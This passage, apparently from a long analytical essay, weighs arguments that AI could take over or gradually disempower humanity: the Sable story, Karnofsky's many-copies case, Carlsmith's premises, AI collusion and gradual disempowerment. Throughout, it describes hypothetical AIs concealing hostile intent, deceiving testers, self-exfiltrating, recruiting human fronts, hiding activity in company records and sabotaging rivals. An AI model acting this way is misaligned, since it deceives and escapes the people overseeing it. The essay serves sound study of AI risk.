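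| Companies start using Sable, and it steals a copy of itself | Starts days later | Customers who run it, stolen money, other people's computers |
| The public gets a smaller version, and Sable gathers money and followers | About two months | Paid and unwitting helpers, employers, laboratories |
| Sable sabotages rival AI projects | About three months | The same helpers, and the whole industrial economy |
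| Sable causes an epidemic, and people hand more and more work to AI and robots | About two and a half years | Workers to run power plants, data centers and factories |
| Sable becomes superintelligent and develops molecular machines | Three years after leaving Galvanic, with about a week of experiments | Very little, since robots can now do the work |

Sable could cause mass death well before it could survive without people. As Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten explains, it doesn't try to kill everyone with a disease, because no one would be left to maintain the data centers it needs to survive. Instead, it releases a disease that kills more slowly. People survive for a while by giving Sable huge amounts of computing power to search for cures, and they build robots to replace the workers who have died.

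This is very close to Sokolsky's argument from the pencil. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would depend on the human economy until robots could run it. But they allow about 3 years for that instead of Sokolsky's 30, partly because an emergency pushes people to automate everything they can. The roboticist Rodney Brooks would consider 3 years far too short. He tells The Spectator, in *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, that deploying robots takes much longer than anyone imagines and that there would be time to stop a malevolent AI. If he is right about the robots, Sable has to stay hidden for longer, which makes the story less probable but not impossible.

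Sable also holds back from improving itself, because it doesn't know how to build a smarter version that would keep its goals. It solves this alignment problem of its own only after three years, and then rapidly becomes a superintelligence. Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that their argument doesn't require an AI that improves itself quickly.

At the start of the story, Sable changes overnight from a product that has passed its safety checks into one that is plotting against its makers. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a document about a video retelling, quotes the book's calculation that a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts as Sable does in those 16 hours. This is possible because Sable becomes smarter when it runs on more chips at once. Alexander complains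 that the authors have invented a technology that produces exactly the sudden jump from safe to dangerous that more moderate researchers don't expect.

His criticism of the story is fair, since nobody has shown that AIs will make such a jump overnight. But the plot may not need one. AI in Context left the special technology out of its video and made Sable more like a scaled-up version of current AIs, running as many separate copies. The plot does need Galvanic to release Sable without noticing what it intends. Either a sudden change or a gradual one that the company's tests missed would make that more likely.

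### Asserted, assumed or not needed

Yudkowsky asserts that an AI could kill everyone almost simultaneously, and he and his colleagues expect AI to pass human ability quickly. The argument from the first critical try depends on neither claim. In the story of Sable, at least three years pass between the test run and the last death, and people die in large numbers during that time. But the argument requires that the AI become impossible to stop before anyone stops it. This would be easier for an AI that developed quickly, but a slower one could also become unstoppable if people failed to notice or could not agree on what to do.

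The 2022 illustration assumes that the AI needs no experiments, as Sokolsky rightly pointed out. The 2025 book drops this assumption. Its AI, Sable, spends months getting access to laboratories, and after becoming superintelligent it needs about a week of experiments, which go quickly because the parts it is testing are so small. If the experiments took much longer, Sable would finish later. It would fail only if people discovered it during the extra time, or if the machines turned out to be impossible.

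Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would always have some contact with the world, and they neither assert nor assume that it could do without. On the book's website, in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they write that a superintelligence with any channel to affect the world for good also has one to affect it for ill. A company that cut off every channel would be safe from its AI but could not use it for anything. According to The Spectator, they also say in the book that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first.

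The authors' wording nevertheless encourages the critics' reading. In item 3, Yudkowsky writes that "unaligned operation at a dangerous level of intelligence kills everybody on Earth", as if running such an AI and dying from it were a single event. In item 2, the AI "will not find it difficult" to become overpowering, and no step in the illustration goes wrong. The book's website describes Sable's rise as an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". According to *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, the authors could have had Galvanic simply tell Sable to improve itself and gone straight from the opening of chapter 7 to the superintelligence of chapter 9, a version they consider entirely plausible. Readers can fairly conclude that the authors expect a very fast takeover, but the argument does not require one.

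They also write that, realistically, people can stop a rogue superintelligence only before it exists. This can hold even if the takeover is slow. Sable depends on people for three years after it escapes and survives because they don't know what it is doing.

Some milder critics have objected to presenting the case this way. Suppose you expect an invasion of the United States but don't know which coast the enemy will land on. If you describe only a landing in the east, someone who shows that the eastern beaches are impassable will think they have refuted you.

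## Takeover in stages by many AIs of human ability

Sokolsky's objection is much weaker against an argument in which no AI becomes far smarter than a person. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes such an argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argues that even AIs of roughly human ability could defeat humanity because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources. He also summarizes the usual case, in which a superintelligence invents overwhelming weapons or manipulates people at will, but his argument does not rely on it.

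He asks readers to imagine skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilization over the internet. If there were nearly as many of them as of us, and their numbers were growing fast, we would be right to worry, even though none of them could come to Earth. He thinks we should worry about a large population of AIs for the same reason.

Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so extinction is only one of the possible outcomes. In this essay he assumes, without arguing for it, that people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and he asks whether those AIs would win.

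### The number of copies

The AI Karnofsky describes can do anything that a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so once training was over, its developer could use the same computers to run a great many copies. In his footnotes, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, which he rounds to 300 million. It could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

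The arithmetic is right, but nobody has measured either input. Karnofsky adapted both from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing human-level AI might need. His running cost is about a tenth of her central estimate. His figure for training is about ten times the computing that she expected to be available in 2036, the year in which he sets his example. At 2021 prices, a training run of that size would have cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of what the whole world produces in a year. (He says that her central estimates would give even more copies, because training would take more computing still, but the AI would then arrive later.)

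Training the largest recent models took far less compute than Karnofsky's figure. One published estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1/2,000 as much. The table shows how much the answer changes with each input.

| Computing used for training | Computing needed per copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (Karnofsky) | About 300 million |
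| 10³⁰ FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | About 30 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | About 160,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | About 16,000 |

The lower rows are hypothetical, because Grok 4 cannot do everything a remote worker can. They show what would happen if somebody found a way to train a human-level AI with that much computing. The first 160,000 copies would be about as many as the staff of one large technology company, which is too few to defeat humanity by numbers alone.

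The true figure could be several times higher. A copy that runs day and night for a year works about as many hours as four full-time employees. If training took only three months, the same computers could run four times as many copies at once. But these corrections are far smaller than a factor of two thousand.

Karnofsky calls his number a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, until there were billions. A population of 160,000 would have to double about eleven times to reach 300 million, which would take five and a half years if it doubled every six months and eleven years if it doubled annually. A smaller start would therefore delay the takeover and require people to keep supplying computers for longer, but it wouldn't rule the takeover out.

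Karnofsky also considers a world in which people cautiously run very few AIs. Most of the world's computers would then be available to an AI that escaped, which the researcher Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." One AI could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, then recruit people to rent more. From the outside, the operation might look like a group of investors running trading software. This route requires an AI that is good at hacking, but it doesn't require 300 million copies on the first day.

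### From useful work to open conflict

In the case Karnofsky considers more likely, people do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. The AIs begin with useful work, such as looking for cheaper ways to run AIs, developing products and trading on financial markets. They deal with people openly, since people employ them. If a company has them work on batteries or drugs, they also run physical experiments in a laboratory the company pays for. They would thus get years of the trial and error that Sokolsky says an AI needs, without having to hide it.

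As the AIs make money, people trust them with more. They help make decisions at the top of companies, and they may operate cars, robots and military drones. The AIs in Karnofsky's story are hostile throughout, but they mostly behave well because this increases their numbers and influence. At this stage they still deal openly with people while hiding their intentions. People occasionally catch one stealing or lying, but they keep using AI.

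The AIs then need control of some computers and equipment. As long as they run on servers in known places, people can switch those servers off or bomb them. So the AIs look for what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories. They might recruit a human ally with threats, lies or sincere promises of good treatment later, and have the ally rent the building. The authorities would have little reason to look inside, because on paper it would belong to a person. Or the AIs might exploit security holes at the company that runs them, so that they can use its machines for their own purposes while its records show them doing the company's work.

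This is the first stage at which the AIs have to conceal what they are doing. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman emphasizes cyberattacks for this reason. By the time an AI is using robots to shoot people or has taken over territory, he says, it will already have done many things it was not supposed to do. He also suggests that we should expect AIs to bargain at least as well as effective human politicians. This is a modest assumption, because politicians have often seized countries through alliances and promises alone. But a politician's supporters usually know whom they are backing, and many people might refuse to back an AI, however well it bargained.

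After that, the AIs reduce their need for people. At the headquarters they build robots and factories and develop weapons, possibly including biological ones. They might also help manufacturers design robots with hidden back doors. Experiments matter most at this stage and are also hardest to hide. AIs no smarter than human engineers would presumably have as many failed prototypes as they do. Carlsmith (*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, 2021) points out that some research requires laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and that people would probably notice the buildings and equipment. He adds that AIs might at some point be able to work openly, with people supporting or tolerating them.

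Karnofsky says least about this stage. He explains how the AIs could get weapons, but not who would mine the metals, make the chips and repair the power lines after a war with the people who do those jobs now. Sokolsky describes the same problem in his pencil argument, and AIs of human ability couldn't solve it by being smarter than people. They could still wait, however long it took, for companies to build a robot industry for the companies' own reasons.

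Open conflict comes last, and only when the AIs expect to win. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people hold off on isolated, hopeless attacks against their government until they see a chance to rise up together. AIs elsewhere in the world would join those at the headquarters. People could shut down the AIs they caught, but they would lose the use of machines they had come to rely on.

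Karnofsky expects some of this to happen quickly. Copying software takes little time, so there could be a huge number of AIs soon after the first. But the takeover could still work if its stages took thirty years, provided that people kept running the AIs and didn't discover what they intended. A slow takeover is less likely to succeed than a fast one, other things being equal, because every extra year gives people another chance to catch the AIs. Developers also regularly replace old models, so an AI that waits too long may be retired before it can act. The success of a slow takeover depends much more on how alert people are than on whether the AIs can do without experiments.

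### What Carlsmith's premises require

Karnofsky assumes the AIs are hostile, and Carlsmith's six premises include reasons to expect that some will be. Thorstad's restatement leaves out several details that matter for the dispute about speed.

In Carlsmith's first premise, the AIs must outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They must also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people. An AI could meet this description without being superintelligent, since it might be brilliant at persuasion and mediocre at chemistry. The only mention of time is the deadline of 2070, which Carlsmith chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He says the main arguments don't depend on it.

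The second and third premises are about the incentives human developers have to build such AIs and the difficulty they face in making them safe. Neither is about how fast an AI improves. In both, Carlsmith has in mind systems that people put to work in the world, and which therefore have contact with it.

Carlsmith's fourth premise is about AIs seeking power and causing more than a trillion dollars of damage in total. The damage could build up over decades and come from many AIs, none of which caused a catastrophe alone. The fifth premise extends this to the disempowerment of nearly everyone, and in the sixth he calls that an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

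None of the six premises mentions speed or says that an AI could do without experiments. Carlsmith lists trial and error among the things that might hold an AI back. If Sokolsky is right about how long experiments take, the fifth premise is less likely to come true by 2070, but not false. Carlsmith never treated that premise as certain. In 2021 he put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

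In Carlsmith's experience, some people assume the risk depends on a dramatic "take-off", and he separates five things they might mean by it. AI might improve very rapidly. It might improve much faster than past trends suggested. One group, or one AI, might get far ahead of everybody else. AI research done by AIs might speed up further AI research. Or a single system might repeatedly improve itself. One can happen without the others. For example, AI could improve rapidly worldwide, in line with earlier trends, with no company ahead. He thinks each would affect the danger, but he assumes none of them.

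Carlsmith also doesn't assume that one AI would defeat all the others. He notes that no single person or government rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in what humans do with it. He thinks people would be in a similarly weak position if a majority of the most capable AIs sought power for themselves and also ran most of the world's science and industry, whether this happened quickly or slowly.

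Bales and colleagues likewise present the argument about power-seeking separately from the argument for rapid self-improvement, which they call the Singularity Hypothesis. They give three reasons why AIs that sought power might get it. The AIs might be far more capable than people, there might be very many of them (a point they credit to Karnofsky), or people might hand them power, as when an army lets AI control its drones. Rapid self-improvement would help explain the first reason, but the other two don't depend on it.

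According to Bales and colleagues, the two arguments overlap in two ways. An AI seeking power might improve itself and so start an intelligence explosion, or people trying to build better AIs might start one and end up with a system that seeks power. But Bales and colleagues cite the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that an AI might see self-improvement as a threat if it couldn't control the goals of its improved successor. If Salib is right, a power-seeking AI is less likely to start an intelligence explosion, but it could still seek money, computers and allies. Refuting the Singularity Hypothesis therefore removes one of three reasons to think that AIs could take power.

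Refuting the claim that AIs would seek power would damage the argument far more, and Thorstad tries to do this without mentioning speed. He doubts that agents pursue power whenever it would be useful. He also points out that Carlsmith's argument needs an even stronger claim, that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks the leading arguments do not establish this.

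Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is some evidence that modern AIs won't interpret instructions as crudely as the machines in older thought experiments, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would do with real power. As Carlsmith observes, a system that understands its situation will know what its testers hope to see, and will have reason to show them that whether or not it shares their aims.

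### Whether the AIs would act together

Karnofsky's version has a weakness that the story of a single superintelligence doesn't. It assumes that the 300 million AIs would cooperate, and their numbers are an advantage only if they do. He says in a footnote that AIs could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other, but he doesn't explain why they would want the same thing.

AIs that are copies of one model have had the same training and should be good at predicting one another. Carlsmith thinks copies might share information and coordinate much better than groups of people do. But identical systems can still have conflicting goals. If each copy wants a high score on its own task, a copy managing a warehouse in Ohio gains nothing from a takeover that helps a copy in Singapore, and it might earn a better score by reporting the plot. Copies may also become less alike as companies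 train them for different jobs.

Large conspiracies are also hard to keep secret. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of telling people about the plan, about 300 of them would do so. This assumes the copies decide independently, which is probably wrong, since whatever kept one quiet would tend to keep the others quiet too. People would also have to believe the 300. Still, the large number of copies that Karnofsky relies on also gives the plan more chances to leak.

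*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) reports growing evidence that AI agents learn to collude. They might not need to exchange messages, since human firms sometimes collude by watching and matching each other's moves. For example, two shops may keep their prices high because each expects the other to match any price cut. However, shops that collude make money every day and risk little if the arrangement breaks down. AIs planning a takeover would have to cooperate for years before they gained anything, and people might delete them all if it failed. Evidence that AIs collude as shops do therefore gives only weak support to predictions that they would cooperate in a takeover.

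This objection applies less to Carlsmith's argument than to Karnofsky's, because Carlsmith says that many uncoordinated AIs could together cause a catastrophe. If a thousand AIs each took some power from people for their own reasons, people could lose control even if no two of the AIs had planned together.

### Whether governments and other AIs would stop them

One critic of Karnofsky's essay objects that it leaves out governments. In the critic's version, by 2036 the United States and China have spent years racing to build human-level AI, each afraid of what will happen if the other gets there first. The winner might have it alone for only six months to two years, and during that time its rival would have strong reasons to steal the technology or attack the data centers. The winner would also struggle to find work for hundreds of millions of new AI employees. Somebody would have to define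 their jobs and organize them, and their inventions would have to go through prototypes, trials and regulators before earning anything.

These are good reasons to expect the early stages to be slower and messier than in Karnofsky's account. But the critic still considers a takeover plausible, partly because the same rivalry could help the AIs. To protect its project from spies and missiles, a government might build a fortified site with its own power supply and an isolated staff. The AIs would then have their headquarters without having to deceive anyone, and generals who had come to depend on them would oppose switching them off.

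Karnofsky adds that people might not attack an AI headquarters even after noticing it. Like many small countries, it might be strong enough to inflict serious losses on an attacker, while the scale of the threat remained unclear. It seems plausible that a government profiting from the AIs would hold back, but less plausible that its enemies would, since they would gain nothing from leaving the site alone.

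Another objection is that if many companies and governments have AIs of similar ability, any group of AIs that attacks people will face others defending them. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries doesn't help if the AIs on every side have different goals from humans and are willing to join forces. The outcome then depends on how many AIs there are, and what resources they have, compared with people. This reply is correct if nearly all the AIs are hostile. If half of them are loyal, people have as many copies on their side as the attackers do, so the large number of copies helps the defense as much as the attack.

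The defending AIs might not need to share human values. Carlsmith expects a world with advanced AI to have much better means of detecting and resisting misbehavior. These could include narrow tools, such as a program that only looks for stolen computing time. Because such tools have no long-term goals, they would gain nothing from a takeover. However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that an AI could make many copies of itself and break into the systems designed to shut it down before people discovered its scheming.

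In an actual war, AIs and people would each have advantages. Carlsmith notes that AIs might survive a biological weapon that killed people, could restore themselves from backups, and might have no home territory for anyone to threaten in return. People would benefit from the world's infrastructure being designed for them.

The outcome would depend heavily on whether AIs from different developers failed in the same way. Carlsmith points out that their safety could be correlated even if the developers never coordinated, because making AIs safe might be easy for all of them or hard for all of them. Suppose ten companies use ten different training methods, each with a 30% chance of producing hostile AIs. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten companies produce hostile AIs is about six in a million. If all ten use the same method and it fails for all of them or for none, the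 chance is 30%.

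## Gradual loss of human influence

Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs seeking power and cooperating to get it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AIs do neither. In their account, each AI may do exactly the job its owner gave it, but people lose influence because AIs become better and cheaper at nearly everything that companies, governments and audiences now want from people.

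The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described something similar in *What failure looks like* (2019), which tells the story of an AI catastrophe in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which leads to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". For example, a city can count reported burglaries more easily than it can measure how safe its residents are, so an AI told to lower the count might discourage people from reporting burglaries. In the second, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually cause sudden breakdowns. Christiano thought things would probably go wrong in this way, rather than in the way he said people usually picture, where a powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

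Only the first part doesn't involve power-seeking AIs. In that part, the harm comes from AIs that pursue a poor substitute for what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if each AI carried out its instructions well, because institutions would no longer have the same reasons to serve people.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

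1. Governments, economies and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If these systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
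4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AIs may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse. A company can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that increase its profits.
6. If the systems all drift in this way, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

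The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A government needs educated workers for a strong economy and motivated soldiers for a strong army. According to Kulveit and colleagues, needs like these pushed states to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order or join a coup. We rarely notice this kind of protection because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

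They make a similar point about culture. A community that adopts a sufficiently harmful ideology tends to collapse, and the ideology disappears with it. If AIs could keep spreading the ideology, it could survive after ruining its human believers.

It is hard to know how much of people's present security comes from being needed. Voters and lawmakers also extended rights because they came to think that others deserved them, and those moral beliefs could outlast the economic reasons. The argument doesn't require dependence to be people's only protection, but people would lose less when institutions stopped needing their work if more of their protection came from law and conviction.

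### From wages to political weight

The chain starts with pay. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, goes to labor, and that this share has been very stable for over a century. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people.

Past inventions destroyed many jobs but still left people to make the decisions. Calculators took over arithmetic, for example, but people still had to decide what to calculate. An AI that could also make those decisions might take the new jobs that technology creates as well as the old ones. A company that insisted on having people check everything would lose business to one that didn't, and students would stop training for work they expected AIs to do. Money that now goes to workers would go to whoever owned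 the AIs.

The next link is demand. Businesses make what paying customers want, and most people can pay because they earn wages. If wages dried up, businesses would increasingly serve other customers, such as AI companies buying chips and power stations. (Households also spend pensions, benefits and income from savings, so their spending wouldn't fall as far as their wages.)

Next, a government that had relied on taxing workers would tax the profits from AI instead. It might collect more money, but it would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

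The last step links revenue to political influence. Workers nobody needs can't exert pressure by striking. If AIs also ran the police and the army, a government would no longer have to worry that officers would refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant, so citizens' votes might have little effect on what the government did.

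This last step is the least certain. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. But it still needs its people to work, so it doesn't show what would happen in a country that no longer needed their labor.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or become richer, but their share of economic power shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

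If AI raises an economy's annual output from 100 units to 500 while labor's share falls from 60% to 12%, workers still receive 60 units. They can buy as much as before if prices haven't changed, but their wages make up a much smaller share of the economy, so businesses have less reason to consider what workers want.

The same wages could also buy less. AI companies might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so 60 units would no longer cover food and rent. Other things, such as entertainment, might be nearly free. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on a system they neither understand nor influence.

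They describe how absolute disempowerment could happen, but they don't show that relative disempowerment must lead to it. People with a small share of an enormous economy could live comfortably for as long as the law protected their property. The authors would still count permanent relative disempowerment as a great loss, because people could no longer direct the economy's resources toward their own ends. (Whether it would eventually kill everyone is a separate matter.)

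Matthew Barnett, commenting under Kulveit's 2025 forum post on *Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether losing relative power is bad. Groups have often lost it through economic growth. The aristocracy did in the industrial revolution, and few people now regret that. He has also argued that humanity's gradual, peaceful disempowerment could be good from an ethically impartial view. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, in a society that still needed human work, so their experience is weak evidence of how safe everyone would be if no human had much power.

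### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In the decisive kind, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale disaster. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms build up and weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh regards decisive risk as the conventional view, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord in support. Ord takes an existential catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events", and describes it as the point at which humanity failed. So critics have some basis for attributing this picture to people worried about AI. But Ord's words don't imply that the decisive event comes soon after someone builds an AGI, or that everyone dies during it. If people permanently lost control in 2060 and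 the last of them died in 2200, the decisive event could still be the loss of control in 2060. Kasirzadeh's own definition of decisive risk also requires the event to be abrupt.

She illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments use AI to watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% of people own over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People who no longer trust any source of information can't cooperate to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

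This story includes a sudden attack, but the attack is disastrous only because earlier harms have left society so fragile. Kasirzadeh allows that a fairly small shock could be enough. Her version therefore needs a trigger, though not one that an AI deliberately chooses. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose the last of their influence without any trigger.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from the collapse of past civilizations. She answers that today's world is much more closely connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that a shock can spread around the world, but it gives less support to the claim that the damage would be permanent, because most economies and supply chains recovered.

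### What the gradual version needs

The account by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require anyone to attack. People could lose control because they could no longer undo what they had done. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano describes a world in which people have made a collective system of AIs much more powerful than themselves. They have nothing to replace it with, and it could stop them if they tried to reverse course. By then, he says, almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI that didn't want people to reverse course. The AIs might resist by ordinary means, as a large employer might oppose a law that would close it down.

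Gradual loss of influence also doesn't require secrecy. Sable and Karnofsky's AIs fail if people discover their plans, but this scenario doesn't involve a plan. Companies announce that they are using AI, and investors reward them for it. People might still not recognize where this was heading, because rapid growth and better public services would look like success.

No single AI has to be especially capable, either. One system could keep accounts while others drafted laws, chose investments or made films. But together they would have to do most of the work that gives people influence now, including physical work. If Sokolsky is right that good robots are decades away, electricians and nurses will keep their bargaining power for decades after accountants lose theirs. Slow progress in robotics would therefore delay a gradual loss of human influence too, although office workers might lose much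 of theirs earlier.

A gradual loss of human influence assumes years of contact with the world. An AI cannot replace a bank manager without dealing with customers and moving money. It wouldn't need to run its own experiments, because companies would test each product before selling it and learn from the failures. In Sokolsky's own timeline, people could lose control while the AGI was taking over the world's supply chains, even if it never turned against them.

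Speed makes this outcome more likely but isn't necessary for it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may change too fast for regulators to respond or for people to learn to resist its worst effects, the way they slowly learned to be wary of spam and online propaganda. If the loss of influence took a century, people would have much more time to adapt. But a gradual process can be fairly quick. Kulveit and colleagues also quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040.

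Gradual loss of human influence involves no single dangerous AI, so tests of individual models could miss it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Leading AI companies typically base their tests of what a model can do on a set of risks that includes the sudden kind. A model could pass all of these tests and still replace millions of people.

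### Ownership and redistribution

The argument from wages has a gap, because people can have an income without working. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people will stop earning wages but calls the economic argument "unconvincing as stated". Some people will still own capital, such as shares and data centers, and will earn a great deal from it. They wouldn't have to outthink AIs, because they could have AIs manage their investments, much as they now pay fund managers.

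This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose economic power. It is less comforting for most individuals, since the same critic expects only a small fraction of people to own the capital. If a few thousand shareholders controlled the world's AIs, humans would still steer events, but nearly everyone outside that group would have lost their influence. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a future in which the economy grows enormously while each person's share of the wealth stays roughly fixed, so anyone who starts without capital stays relatively poor forever.

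Owning capital at the start may not be enough to keep influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs, because they owned land when fortunes were being made in factories. Ordinary savers could have the same difficulty with AI, because many fast-growing companies are private and the law often keeps small investors out of them. A critic answers that such rules would restrict AIs at least as much as people. That seems right, and it suggests that well-connected investors would benefit rather than machines.

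Governments could also respond by taxing the profits and sharing them out. This looks affordable. In the imaginary economy above, workers receive 60 of the 500 units. A 14% tax on the other 440 would raise about 62, enough to double what they receive. Kulveit and colleagues don't deny that redistribution could keep people comfortable, but they worry that it would leave everyone dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, someone who lives on government payments has nothing to fall back on if the payments stop.

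Astral Codex Ten notes that modern democracies redistribute wealth partly out of self-interest, because national power depends on a strong economy. If a strong economy no longer required a healthy and educated population, that motive would weaken.

People can depend on the state and still have considerable political influence, as many retired people on state pensions do. But their governments need younger people to work, and many of those workers have parents on pensions and expect to receive pensions themselves. Redistribution would be most secure if voters established it while governments still needed them, because they could later defend an existing right instead of trying to win a new one.

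The critical response takes one other version of the argument more seriously. In it, AIs don't seek power but are moderately misaligned, so the people who rely on them gradually get less of what they want. The critic considers this version distinct and interesting but is not convinced it is plausible. If that is the strongest version, the danger comes partly from misaligned AIs after all, and better alignment would reduce it.

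### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences made a different kind of criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026. He argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes a society that slides toward disaster with hardly any opposition. He says that every feedback loop in their accounts makes the danger worse, and that they leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes a response that limits it. For instance, job losses could lead to protests, and the protests to laws that slow automation.

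Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farmworkers destroyed threshing machines. Opposition to AI has already begun. Screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on its use, and activists have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt the data that companies use to train their models. The workers at risk now are often highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organize. He can imagine politics dividing between people who depend on AI for their living and people it has displaced.

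He also doubts that the whole world would follow the same path. The European Union has a strong tradition of employment protection, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy, so both might slow or redirect the use of AI in ways the United States would not. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, writing that if some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries whose people have lost the most influence.

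Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect superhuman AI, possibly before it exists. If enough voters believed that superintelligence was two years away, they might force a government to ban the largest training runs, whether or not they were right, and so help prevent the superintelligence they expected.

He somewhat overstates his case when he says that the gradual accounts contain only harmful feedback. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk allows for temporary recoveries, and she mentions citizens resisting surveillance, although in her example governments respond by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution and propose many remedies, including limits on what AIs may own and taxes on AI revenue. But neither paper works out a future in which resistance succeeds, so his complaint that they neglect conflict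 is fair.

Jedlička's examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. A strike hurts an employer only while it needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that this need will disappear. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early, when the losses are still small and fewer people feel a reason to fight. Jedlička also accepts that a government might suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

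The history of the British monarchy illustrates both sides. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though he no longer decides what they are or how to spend them. People could likewise keep formal authority over AIs but lose actual control. But British kings didn't give up their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he tried to rule against Parliament. If humans lost power in a similar way, there would be open conflict, and the loss would look more like a takeover than a slow decline.

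### What adoption and employment figures can settle

The clearest economic sign of gradual disempowerment would be a lasting fall in labor's share of income. That share was still around 60% in the US data that Kulveit and colleagues retrieved in December 2024, so at that time the process by which people lose political influence as they lose wages had not visibly begun.

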